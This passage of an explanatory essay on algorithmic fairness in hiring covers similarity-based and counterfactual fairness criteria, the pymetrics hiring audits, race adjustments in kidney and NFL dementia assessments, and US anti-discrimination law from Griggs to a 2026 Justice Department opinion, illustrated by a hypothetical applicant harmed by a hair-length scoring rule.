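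Asking for the distance between every pair of 1,000 people would take 499,500 numerical questions. With this method, for a fixed permitted error, the number of numerical questions grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so it about doubles between 1,000 people and a million. But sorting 1,000 people around one reference person takes about 9,000 comparisons, so 156 reference people would require about 1.4 million. The method therefore asks the judge fewer of the difficult numerical questions but may not save time. To cover people the judge has never seen, the developer trains models to predict whether someone is within a given distance of each reference person. Ilvento assumes that models can learn this.

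The measure is guaranteed to be close to the judge's own, so if the judge thinks hair matters, the measure will count hair. Ilvento also assumes either a single judge or several who always agree. A relaxed version lets the judge give imprecise numbers and call some comparisons too close to decide, but it doesn't resolve disagreements between judges.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) uses judgments about pairs of people instead of a measure of similarity. A judge looks at two people and says that they should be treated the same, that one should do at least as well as the other, or that the pair needs no rule. An algorithm then finds the most accurate model that keeps violations of these answers within a set limit. The answers don't have to be consistent with one another.

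This approach can handle A's complaint about B, which the Lipschitz condition misses because the condition is symmetric. If a judge says that A should do at least as well as B, the weight on hair can't exceed 0.225 points per centimetre. At any lower weight A keeps her job, but the firm still hires three men and one woman.

### Whether people agree

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) had ten people judge whether defendants in the COMPAS data were similar, using 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, with race left out of the profiles. On Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the judges scored 0.55 for the Black defendants and 0.51 for the white defendants. If the judges called half the pairs similar, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two judges would agree on about 77% of pairs on average.

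Thirty Black and thirty white respondents then judged how large a gap between the risk scores of similar defendants was acceptable. They agreed less, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.43. By one estimate, the median acceptable gap was 0.035 among Black respondents and 0.060 among white respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1, but this difference could be due to chance. Answers varied more within each group, with the middle half ranging from 0.020 to 0.100 among Black respondents and from 0.035 to 0.178 among white respondents.

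Shah also shows that satisfying every judge can require much larger changes to scores than satisfying any one of them. Suppose five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and similar people's scores may differ by at most 0.05. One judge says that the first person is like the second and the third is like the fourth. Another says that the second is like the third and the fourth is like the fifth. A developer can satisfy either judge without moving any score by more than 0.1. Satisfying both judges links all five people in a chain, so the first and last scores can be at most 0.2 apart, and moving them equally means moving each by at least 0.4.

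In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) tested which personal characteristics people consider relevant to individual fairness. They showed 234 people 14 pairs of real defendants with similar criminal records. In each pair, a model had rated one defendant low-risk and the other high-risk. Some participants saw only the criminal records, and others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

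| Information shown | Ratings calling the different predictions fair |
| --- | --- |
| Criminal record only | 54.0% |
| Criminal record and race | 55.9% |
| Criminal record and sex | 54.2% |
| Criminal record and age | 58.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Participants were almost evenly divided even when they saw only the criminal records, which the researchers had chosen because they were similar. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a similarity measure should include age and sex but not race. The ratings don't support that distinction, which rests partly on legal arguments and on participants' optional comments. In most of the 66 comments that mentioned age, participants used it to justify the different predictions, while in 11 of the 13 that mentioned race, they dismissed it as irrelevant.

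Jung and colleagues showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of COMPAS defendants each. The students required equal treatment for 1,432 of the 2,150 pairs. Meeting some students' demands increased the model's error much more than meeting others'. Under a moderately strict version of the rule, the error rate varied by almost eight percentage points between students who had each marked about 16 pairs for equal treatment. The error rate without any fairness rule was 32%. The study didn't measure whether students agreed about the same pairs. The students also had no personal stake in the system, and Jung and colleagues warn against using the results to change policy on COMPAS.

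People can also agree about a defendant's risk but disagree about how to treat that person. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) had 20 people who had served on juries rate 200 defendants. One juror would have granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants whom that juror considered extremely likely to reoffend, while at least one other would have granted it to none of the defendants they placed in that category.

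Wang and colleagues used the risk ratings to learn similarity measures, assuming that defendants with similar ratings are alike. The learned measures were significantly better than simple distances between features at identifying which of two defendants was more like a third, but only slightly better at predicting ratings. The assumption is questionable because a juror could give two people the same rating for different reasons, one of them prejudiced.

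People still disagree when they are asked to judge features instead of comparing people. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) surveyed 576 people about the information COMPAS uses and found no clear consensus on whether several of the features were fair to use in bail decisions.

### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher argues that even if people agreed on how to measure similarity, individual fairness would not adequately define fairness, because a decision maker can treat similar people similarly by treating everyone badly. A college that rejects every applicant satisfies the criterion, as does a risk tool that adds the same unjustified amount to everyone's score. One reply is that these cases are unjust but not unfair. Fleisher answers that a rejected applicant could rightly call the treatment unfair, and that a narrower idea of fairness would be less useful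 for making machine learning ethical.

In a milder example from Shah's experiments, moving every COMPAS risk score towards 0.5, until the gaps between scores were a tenth of their original size, cut the measured violation rate from 22% to zero. It changed no decisions at a threshold of 0.5. If the firm did the same to its hair-length scores and moved the threshold with them, A would still be rejected.

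Another objection is that the measure can encode the bias it should prevent. Using more judges averages out their random errors, but not a bias they share. Suppose every judge unconsciously adds 0.1 to the distance between a man and an equally qualified woman with long hair. The average distance is then also 0.1 too large, and the Lipschitz condition allows the firm to make her chance of being hired ten percentage points lower than his.

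Fleisher accepts that ethics needs human judgement. Philosophers also rely on intuitions, and they test them against principles and theories. Fleisher suggests using individual criteria alongside group criteria, because group criteria can reveal a bias that is visible only across many decisions. In this example, a group criterion could show that the firm hires too few women. It would help A less, because the hair-length rule that rejected her satisfied a group criterion.

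Fleisher also argues that individual fairness presupposes the moral judgements it is supposed to provide. One imagined university favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes Black students less likely to succeed. Another adds points to Black applicants' test scores to offset bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. The first uses race to predict success, while the second uses it to promote diversity and perhaps to redress past injustice. Each can satisfy the Lipschitz condition under some measure of similarity. To say that only one of these measures is acceptable, we already need a view about when it is fair to use race. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) makes the related criticism that the criterion is very weak for some choices of features and measure.

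Defenders of individual fairness can accept much of this. If the similarity measure is public, as Dwork and colleagues wanted, people can at least see which moral judgements a decision maker has made. Fleisher agrees that the criterion is useful as one tool among several, but rejects it as a definition of fairness.

The last objection is that some values have no common scale. Suppose an employer can't decide between an applicant with more experience and one who has overcome more hardship. If the two were exactly equal overall, an extra month of experience would be enough to decide between them. Often it wouldn't be, which suggests that the employer is not comparing amounts of a single quantity. Fleisher concludes that for many tasks no numerical distance can represent similarity. This problem affects Jung and colleagues' method less, since a judge can leave a difficult pair without a rule.

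### How the firm would have treated her as a man

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with an imagined version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. To check this, a developer needs a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how group membership and other factors produce a person's features. The calculation has three steps:

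1. Use the person's record to infer background factors that group membership did not cause.
2. Change the person's group in the model.
3. Recalculate the features that depend on group membership, and then the prediction.

A plain flip test changes a person's group label without recalculating the person's other features, and some accounts confuse it with counterfactual fairness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes counterfactual fairness as requiring the same decision with all other attributes held constant, and Benítez-Peña and colleagues define a person's counterfactual as an identical record with a different group label. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what group membership doesn't cause.

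They use car insurance to illustrate the difference between a flip test and counterfactual fairness. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars passes a flip test, because changing a customer's recorded race changes neither the car's colour nor the price. It fails counterfactual fairness, because some customers would have chosen a different colour if they had belonged to another group. In a linear version of the example, the insurer can correct for the group's taste in cars by including race in its model.

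A's result depends on what we think being a woman has changed. The table uses the hair-length rule with 0.3 points per centimetre. A's actual score is 14.6, and the firm rejects her.

| Assumption | Experience as a man (years) | Hair as a man (cm) | Score as a man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip test, only the recorded sex changes | 14 | 2 | 14.6 |
| A would have short hair whatever her sex | 14 | 2 | 14.6 |
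| A would have the same hair as the other men | 14 | 12 | 17.6 |
| As above, and being a woman cost her 4.25 years of experience | 18.25 | 12 | 21.85 |

On either of the last two assumptions, the firm would have hired her if she were a man, so the rule is not counterfactually fair to her. If she would have worn her hair short anyway, her score doesn't change and the test detects no unfairness in her rejection. It does detect that the rule favours B, the woman the firm hired, whose score would fall from 17.6 to 8.6 if she were a man with 12 centimetres of hair.

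The firm can't settle this from A's record, which shows only her life as a woman. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone applying the test has to choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge how close they are to the real one. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations are a strong assumption.

If being a woman did reduce A's experience by 4.25 years, hiring on experience alone isn't counterfactually fair either. Adding 4.25 years to every woman's experience and ignoring hair would be counterfactually fair. A firm might reply that it needs the experience, whatever caused the gap. Variants of the criterion allow the firm to use experience by letting group membership affect a prediction through some features but not others. Somebody then has to decide which effects are acceptable.

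The criterion also doesn't test whether a feature is relevant to the job. Kusner and colleagues prove that any prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only factors that group membership doesn't cause. Suppose being a woman adds the same amount to anyone's hair length. A rule that rewards people for having hair longer than their sex's average would then be counterfactually fair, but would still count heavily against A.

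The test compares each person only with themselves, but it is closely related to a group criterion, demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two are basically equivalent, and one direction is easy to see. If every woman would get the same prediction had she been a man, and the background factors have the same distribution in both groups, then the predictions must have the same distribution too. The eight applicants don't meet the second condition, so the firm still hires three men and one woman after 4.25 years are added to the women's experience.

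### Changing the name on a CV

A flip test is easy to run on a language model. A tester gives the model the same CV twice, once with a typical woman's name and once with a typical man's, and compares its recommendations. The tester can also state the applicant's sex or race directly. If the recommendations differ consistently, the name or label is affecting them. Names can also suggest age, class or nationality, so the tester needs a range of names to attribute the difference to sex.

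If the recommendations are the same, we learn much less, because both copies of the CV contain the same proxies. A model that favours human-computer interaction over machine learning, as in Fazelpour and Lipton's example, gives a machine-learning CV the same low rating under a woman's name as under a man's. The model passes the test even though it penalises women in machine learning. To detect this, the tester would have to compare CVs from the two subfields, after first deciding which ones describe equally good candidates.

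## What deployed systems show

Applicant A is imaginary, and no university used the model under which the five women lost out in Lipton and colleagues' admissions study. It is harder to establish whether real employers have rejected people like A because of a fairness adjustment. The closest evidence comes from one hiring company, and the researchers who studied it were looking for other problems. Medicine has clearer cases of harm to individuals, but they involve a different kind of adjustment.

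### Three million applicants, one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the employer's current staff from that of random people in its database. The model recommends applications that score above 0.5. The other 42% or so probably never reach a human reader.

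The researchers compared each racial group with the most-recommended one and defined adverse impact as a statistically significant violation of the 80% rule. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions they could test (10.6%). Those positions received almost 40,000 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications from that group. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.74% of all applications from Asian applicants.

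If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed, which implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points. Very few positions had adverse impact by sex, with 17 against women and one against men.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one of these positions. The summary also says that such tools increase racial bias. The data can't establish an increase, because they don't show how the same employers would have screened the same people without the tool.

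### How pooled figures hid the gaps

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 90%, above the 80% minimum. An earlier analysis by pymetrics had also found no problem in pooled figures. Stanford HAI explains the discrepancy with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. An illustration with invented numbers follows.

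| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 117% |
| Finance job | 35 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 70% |
| Both jobs | 105 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 95% |

The extra recommendations for the warehouse job cancel out the shortfall in finance, but they do not help someone who wants to work in finance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend testing each position separately. They expect that their count is too low, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and they excluded positions with too little data.

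### Whether the models were adjusted for parity

These findings are relevant to A's case only if pymetrics adjusted its models to make group rates more equal. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined the company's code in the summer of 2020 for *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). The company funded the audit through a grant to the auditors' university and paid in full before it saw the findings. Four of its employees co-authored the paper but did not write or change the audit's methods or results.

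Pymetrics used race and sex to choose among models, although the models took neither as an input. It tested candidate models on a separate set of more than 10,000 past players whose race and sex it knew. It then searched for a combination of game traits that predicted well and kept the lowest group's pass rate at or above 80% of the highest group's. If no model passed, it deployed none.

In a fuller report on the same audit, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues add that this ratio guided the search for traits. Before training, staff could also see how each trait correlated with race and sex and remove any they considered biased. The auditors say that demographic data was used for testing after training. But the test results helped decide which traits the final model used, so the method is a disparate learning process in the sense used above.

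Trindel, one of the pymetrics co-authors, explains that this approach reflects the legal thinking of compliance experts, who consider a hiring procedure fair only if it neither treats people differently because of their group nor disadvantages a group in its results. Other vendors also remove features that reveal group membership. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, several have stopped using visual signals from video interviews because these encode race and gender.

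Removing a trait can harm the same people as the hair-length rule, though that rule worked differently, by adding weight to an irrelevant feature. If a firm stops counting experience because men have more of it, A's 14 years no longer count, and she keeps her job only if she does well against B and C on the remaining traits.

The game traits carried some information about group membership. In the one full dataset the auditors received, between 30% and 47% of the 64 traits differed significantly between men and women, depending on the statistical test. Between 18% and 33% of the comparisons between racial groups were also significant. With nearly 11,000 people in the data, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, so these figures don't measure how accurately anyone could infer race or sex from the games.

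The auditors tried to trick the system into approving a biased model and failed, and they concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. The gaps found later are compatible with that result, because the company tested each model on past players before using it, and the people who apply for a particular job may differ from them. Wilson and colleagues raised this concern themselves. They were partly reassured because pymetrics said it retested its models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but they did not audit the retesting.

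The adjustment may also have harmed individuals even though gaps remain. In the example of the eight applicants, A loses her place before the firm reaches parity.

### Whether either study could detect someone like A

The auditors agreed in advance not to question the company's choice of the 80% rule or test combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance. They compared the pass rates of whole groups, so they could not tell whether the adjustment replaced some members of a group with other members of the same group.

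The auditors' work on missing data illustrates the limitation. Some players skip games or lose results to technical faults, and this happened more often to Black players. Pymetrics filled the gaps with the median result for all players, which would make a strong player with missing results look average on those traits. The auditors tried six other ways of filling the gaps and found that the choice made little difference to the approved model's pass-rate ratio at the thresholds the company used. This is good evidence that the method did not distort the group comparison, but particular players could still have had better or worse results under a different method.

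Bommasani and colleagues had a score for every application, but only from the models that pymetrics deployed. They could not see what an unadjusted model would have recommended, so they could not tell whether the adjustment caused any applicant to be rejected. They also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

Their results on repeated rejection suggest how far such a harm could spread. The company reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so models that weigh the same traits similarly will tend to reject the same people. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to exactly ten. Both rates are higher than expected if the decisions were independent, although the 4% is only about 20 of 522 people. If an adjustment had penalised some of these applicants for resembling the majority, it could have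 done so at several employers. But they may simply have had game results that few employers wanted.

### Race terms in medicine

Two medical adjustments that openly used race demonstrably changed decisions about individuals. Both were meant to make assessments more accurate, not to equalise results, so they are only an analogy for A's case. But they test the idea that people are safe as long as a rule uses group membership openly.

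The first example is kidney function, which doctors estimate from creatinine, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A high level suggests that the kidneys are failing. In research data, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. A widely used equation published by the CKD-EPI research group in 2009 therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159.

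A 50-year-old man has a creatinine level of 3.7 milligrams per decilitre, which doctors use to estimate his kidney function. In the United States, an adult can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once this estimate is 20 millilitres per minute or lower.

| Equation | Estimated kidney function | Can start the wait? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 equation, patient not Black | 18.0 | Yes |
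| 2009 equation, patient Black | 20.8 | No |
| 2021 equation, any race | 19.1 | Yes |

If the man is Black and typical of the Black participants in the research, 20.8 may be close to his true figure. But if his creatinine reflects his kidney function as it typically does in other patients, his true figure is about 18. Because the equation applies an average that does not describe him, he then has to wait until his kidneys get worse.

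The same research group published an equation without race in 2021. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022. From January 2023, it required hospitals to find Black patients on the waiting list whom the old equations had delayed and credit them with the lost time. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had received credit, averaging about two years, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the system. The race term had affected these patients' place in the queue, but the count does not show how many had inaccurate estimates, because most had never had their kidney function measured directly.

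Removing race also introduced new errors. In the research group's tests, the 2009 equation typically overestimated Black participants' kidney function by 3.7 points. The 2021 equation typically underestimated it by 3.6 and overestimated other people's by 3.9. An underestimate can help a patient join the waiting list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to prescribe too low a dose of a drug or turn away a healthy kidney donor. Also measuring cystatin C, a second blood marker that depends less on muscle, makes the estimate more accurate and reduces the difference between groups.

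The second adjustment affected retired American football players. A legal settlement with the National Football League (NFL) covered more than 20,000 of them and paid those with dementia and certain other conditions. To judge how far a player's mental abilities had declined, examiners compared his test scores with norms, the typical scores of similar people. They often used separate, lower norms for Black people, so a Black player had to score worse than a white player to show the same decline. The norms were especially misleading for Black players whose abilities had once been well above the assumed average, because they could decline a great deal and still appear normal.

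Two retired players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued over this practice in 2020. The NFL agreed to abandon it in 2021, and a judge approved new race-neutral norms in 2022. In the first round of corrections, the settlement's administrators rescored the tests of 646 Black men. Sixty-one now qualified as having early or moderate dementia, and nearly 250 more had milder decline that entitled them to further testing and treatment.

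These cases are evidence that openness alone doesn't protect individuals. The kidney equation took race as an explicit input and still delayed patients who did not fit their group's average. The cases don't refute Lipton and colleagues' argument for using group membership openly, because their rule lowers the threshold for the disadvantaged group and still accepts every member the unconstrained model would accept, whereas the medical adjustments in effect raised the threshold for Black people. The harm also differed from that of the hair-length rule. Multiplying every Black patient's estimate by the same number leaves the order among those patients unchanged, so none of them lost out to a healthier Black patient, but they were disadvantaged relative to similar patients of other races.

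The harm was easier to correct because the race term was a single published number. A hospital could remove it and recalculate a patient's estimate from old blood tests. There is no single number to remove for an applicant whom pymetrics rejected, because the adjustment affects which traits the model uses and how much each one counts.

### The comparison nobody has published for pymetrics

To tell whether a fairness adjustment harmed people like A, a researcher needs decisions about the same people with and without it. For each job, the company would train a second model on the same players, choosing traits only for accuracy, and score the job's real applicants with both models. The researcher could then count how many members of each group gained a recommendation and how many lost one.

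Much of this is feasible. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score 1,000 random applicants with 495 of its models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for, and received results for 939 applicants. According to Wilson and colleagues, the company also logged the samples and intermediate results from each model's training, which would help it rebuild a model without the adjustment. But a new study would need a different sample, because only 3.6% of applicants reported that they were Black, so a random 939 would include about 34 of them.

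The researcher would also have to check which applicants lost a recommendation. One way is to train a model to predict race from game results, and use it to test whether the Black applicants who lost a recommendation had results more like those of white applicants than did the Black applicants who kept or gained one. Because pymetrics picks some of its training data at random, both models would need several training runs.

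It is harder to find out whether the people who lost out were well qualified, but data on current employees could partly answer this. Employers already give pymetrics performance data on the staff whose game play it uses for training. A researcher could leave some high performers out of the training data and check whether the adjusted model rejects any whom the unadjusted model accepts. Each job provides only 50 to 100 such people, so the researcher would have to combine many jobs, and employers may be unwilling to disclose their staff's race.

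Standard software does not routinely make this comparison. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that the common open-source fairness toolkits work mainly at the group level, and proposes a tool that would run alongside an employer's applicant system and audit individual decisions. Such a tool could detect harm to someone like A only if it also had the unadjusted model's decision. Outside researchers can't produce that decision without the vendor's help, and Bommasani and colleagues had access to the pymetrics data only until the end of 2025. They expect their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider making access for researchers compulsory.

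## Whether the law protects the person or the group

If applicant A could see the unadjusted model's decision, she could prove that she lost the job because of the fairness adjustment. To win in court, she would also have to show that the adjustment was unlawful. The main US statute on job discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It protects "any individual", but one of the two kinds of claim it allows starts from a comparison between groups. A would have trouble with either kind of claim. G, the man with 12 years of experience who also lost his place under the hair-length rule, has a better case.

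### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as rejecting a man because he is a man, even without hostility to men. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages one group without enough justification, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. This requirement disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no significant connection to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

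*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) describes how a disparate-impact case proceeds. The plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the employer's needs.

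The four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, comes from guidelines that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, EEOC, 2024).

Courts use the rule only as a rough guide, partly because it ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with ten. The ratio is 20/30, or 67%, so both firms fall below the rule's 80% threshold. But if the smaller firm hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would indicate adverse impact against men. Even the larger firm's gap is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though it easily would be with 1,000 applicants of each sex.

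### Why employers end up with group-blind adjustments

A cautious developer worries that using sex as an input risks disparate treatment and that leaving a large gap between men and women risks disparate impact. A disparate learning process seems to avoid both risks, which is why pymetrics and other vendors have used one.

But disparate-impact law does not require the hair-length rule. The firm could have defended hiring on experience by showing that experience matters for the job. A plaintiff could not easily have offered the hair-length rule as an alternative that served the firm equally well, because in Lipton and colleagues' simulation it was much less accurate than the unconstrained model.

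Raghavan and Kim explain that validating a selection test under the federal guidelines is technically complex and expensive, and that the agencies don't ask for a validation study if the test has no adverse impact. Employers therefore have a strong incentive to keep the ratio above 80% so that they don't have to validate the test. Raghavan and Kim warn that the ratio is a worse guide when developers train models to meet it than when a court uses it to look for past discrimination, because developers can game it. For example, a model that replaces A with B and C has a high ratio.

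The guidelines also encourage a better kind of adjustment. If two procedures identify capable workers about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. A developer can follow that advice by comparing models built from job-related features, without scoring anyone higher for an unrelated trait such as hair.

### True generalisations about a group

In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted this generalisation but ruled against the department. Many women do not live as long as the average man, and those women paid more without getting any extra benefit. The Court asked whether each employee would have been treated the same if her sex had been different.

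Group-specific thresholds fail that test, because a man who scores between the women's cut-off and the men's would have got the job if he were a woman. The employer can't defend the thresholds by saying that past managers underrated women on average, because that is also a generalisation, and some of the women helped by the lower cut-off may not have been underrated.

A disparate learning process passes the test on its face, since changing A's recorded sex does not change her score. But the reasoning in *Manhart* still supports her complaint. The rule relies on women's tendency to have longer hair, and A loses her job because she doesn't fit that tendency.

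A could also point to *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). An accounting firm put off making a woman a partner, and one partner advised her to dress more femininely and have her hair styled. The Court treated this stereotyping as evidence of sex discrimination. The hair-length rule also rewards women for looking feminine. But it gives men the same points for long hair, so the firm using it would reply that it would have rejected a man with A's record too.

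### Balanced results and a biased step

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a state agency that required candidates for promotion to pass a written test. Black candidates did much worse on the test than white candidates, but the agency then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
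| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 68% |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 170% |

Four Black employees who failed the test sued, and the agency argued that its final results favoured Black candidates. The Court rejected this "bottom line" defence by five votes to four, because Title VII protects each employee and not only the group as a whole. Under the federal guidelines, enforcement agencies should still not examine individual steps, in most cases, when the whole process has no adverse impact. This policy covers which employers the agencies pursue and doesn't prevent an applicant from suing.

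Under the decision, an employer can't defend an irrelevant test by giving women a lower cut-off, because women who fail at the lower cut-off can still challenge the test. The same applies to a disparate learning process that keeps a biased requirement but offsets its effect on women's overall selection rate elsewhere in the model.

A has no claim under *Teal*, because she would have to identify a step that disadvantages women as a group. Scoring on experience does, but she has plenty of it, and the points for hair favour women. G has a stronger claim. Scoring on hair length disadvantages men and has nothing to do with the job, and under *Teal* the firm can't defend it by noting that it hired two men and two women. The firm's best reply is that Title VII lets a court treat the elements of a hiring process as one practice if they can't be separated, and that the combined score selects half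 of each group. That reply is weak for a linear model, because anyone with access can read its weights, but it would be stronger for a neural network.

### The 1991 ban on adjusting scores

Before 1991, many state employment offices reported applicants' results on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group, so a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same percentile could have very different raw scores. Xu and Strohmer call this relative similarity. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

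This rules out group-specific thresholds for hiring tests almost explicitly, however accurate they are. It is less clear whether a score that a model computes from a CV is an "employment related test". The games that pymetrics uses fit the phrase more easily. The ban doesn't cover lending or university admissions, where other laws apply.

A disparate learning process applies the same weights to everyone's answers, so it does not adjust any applicant's result because of their group. A challenger would have to argue that choosing the weights to help women alters the results "on the basis of" sex.

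The law has sometimes allowed employers to prefer a lower-scoring candidate under a voluntary affirmative action plan. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court allowed a county to promote a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75. The job was in a category of 238 skilled positions, none of them held by a woman. The county treated sex as one factor in choosing among qualified people, which differs considerably from setting a fixed cut-off for every woman who applies.

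### Ricci and Ames

New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams in 2003. On the exam for lieutenant, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, and no Black candidate ranked high enough for the vacant posts. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and discarded the results. Firefighters who had done well sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. The Court held that an employer may discard results because of race only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. A statistical gap alone isn't enough, because the employer may be able to justify the test.

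A firm that lowered the women's threshold after seeing the scores would need the same evidence, and the 1991 ban would still apply. The timing of training matters for a disparate learning process because the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A developer who finishes training before anyone applies can rely on that passage, but one who retrains the model because of a particular pool's results and then rescores the same people is acting more like New Haven did.

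In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over and demoted her because of her sexual orientation. The lower courts required majority-group plaintiffs to produce extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement because Title VII gives every individual the same protection.

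G can therefore challenge a group-specific threshold under the same standard as a woman. *Ames* also makes it easier for him to challenge a disparate learning process, but he still has to prove that the firm treated him worse because he is a man. A has to prove that the firm rejected her because she is a woman, but the firm adopted the rule to hire more women.

### Is using group membership in training lawful?

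The Supreme Court has not decided whether a developer commits disparate treatment by using group membership only in training. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues read *Ricci* as a reason to build fairness into a model from the start instead of correcting its results later. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), the law professor Jason Bent looked for a justification in affirmative action law and concluded that it leaves some room for such models.

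Pauline Kim, Raghavan's co-author, objects in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that affirmative action law matters only if the developer has discriminated against someone, and that many ways of taking race into account when building a model do not discriminate. A developer who finds that a model predicts poorly for Black applicants and collects better data has not taken anything white applicants were entitled to. Lipton and colleagues' argument about full encoding, by contrast, leaves little room for a legal distinction between considering race when training a model and considering it when using the model.

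The federal government now takes a much stricter view. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, argues that even a neutral measure, if its purpose is to alter racial balance, intentionally discriminates against the members of the group that is "balanced down". On that view, a model trained to reach racial parity is unlawful even though an applicant's race is never one of its inputs. The opinion would presumably treat sex similarly, since it cites an appeals court decision that extended *Ricci* to sex.

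This part of the opinion has little support. It relies on a 2026 voting-rights case, *Louisiana v. Callais*, and on a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy. The appeals court had upheld the policy, which was neutral on its face but meant to increase diversity.

The dispute would be easier to resolve if lawyers looked at what the training changed. Kim's argument is strong when a developer removes an irrelevant feature that held women back. It gives little support to the hair-length rule, which did not correct a flaw in the original model and gave weight to hair length only because it indicates sex.

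### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority.

The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. Its central argument is that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race, and the Constitution forbids the government to push them into it. To avoid that conflict, the opinion reads Title VII narrowly:

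- Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection to the job.
- The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the gap.
- The plaintiff must also show that an alternative would work equally well, taking cost into account.
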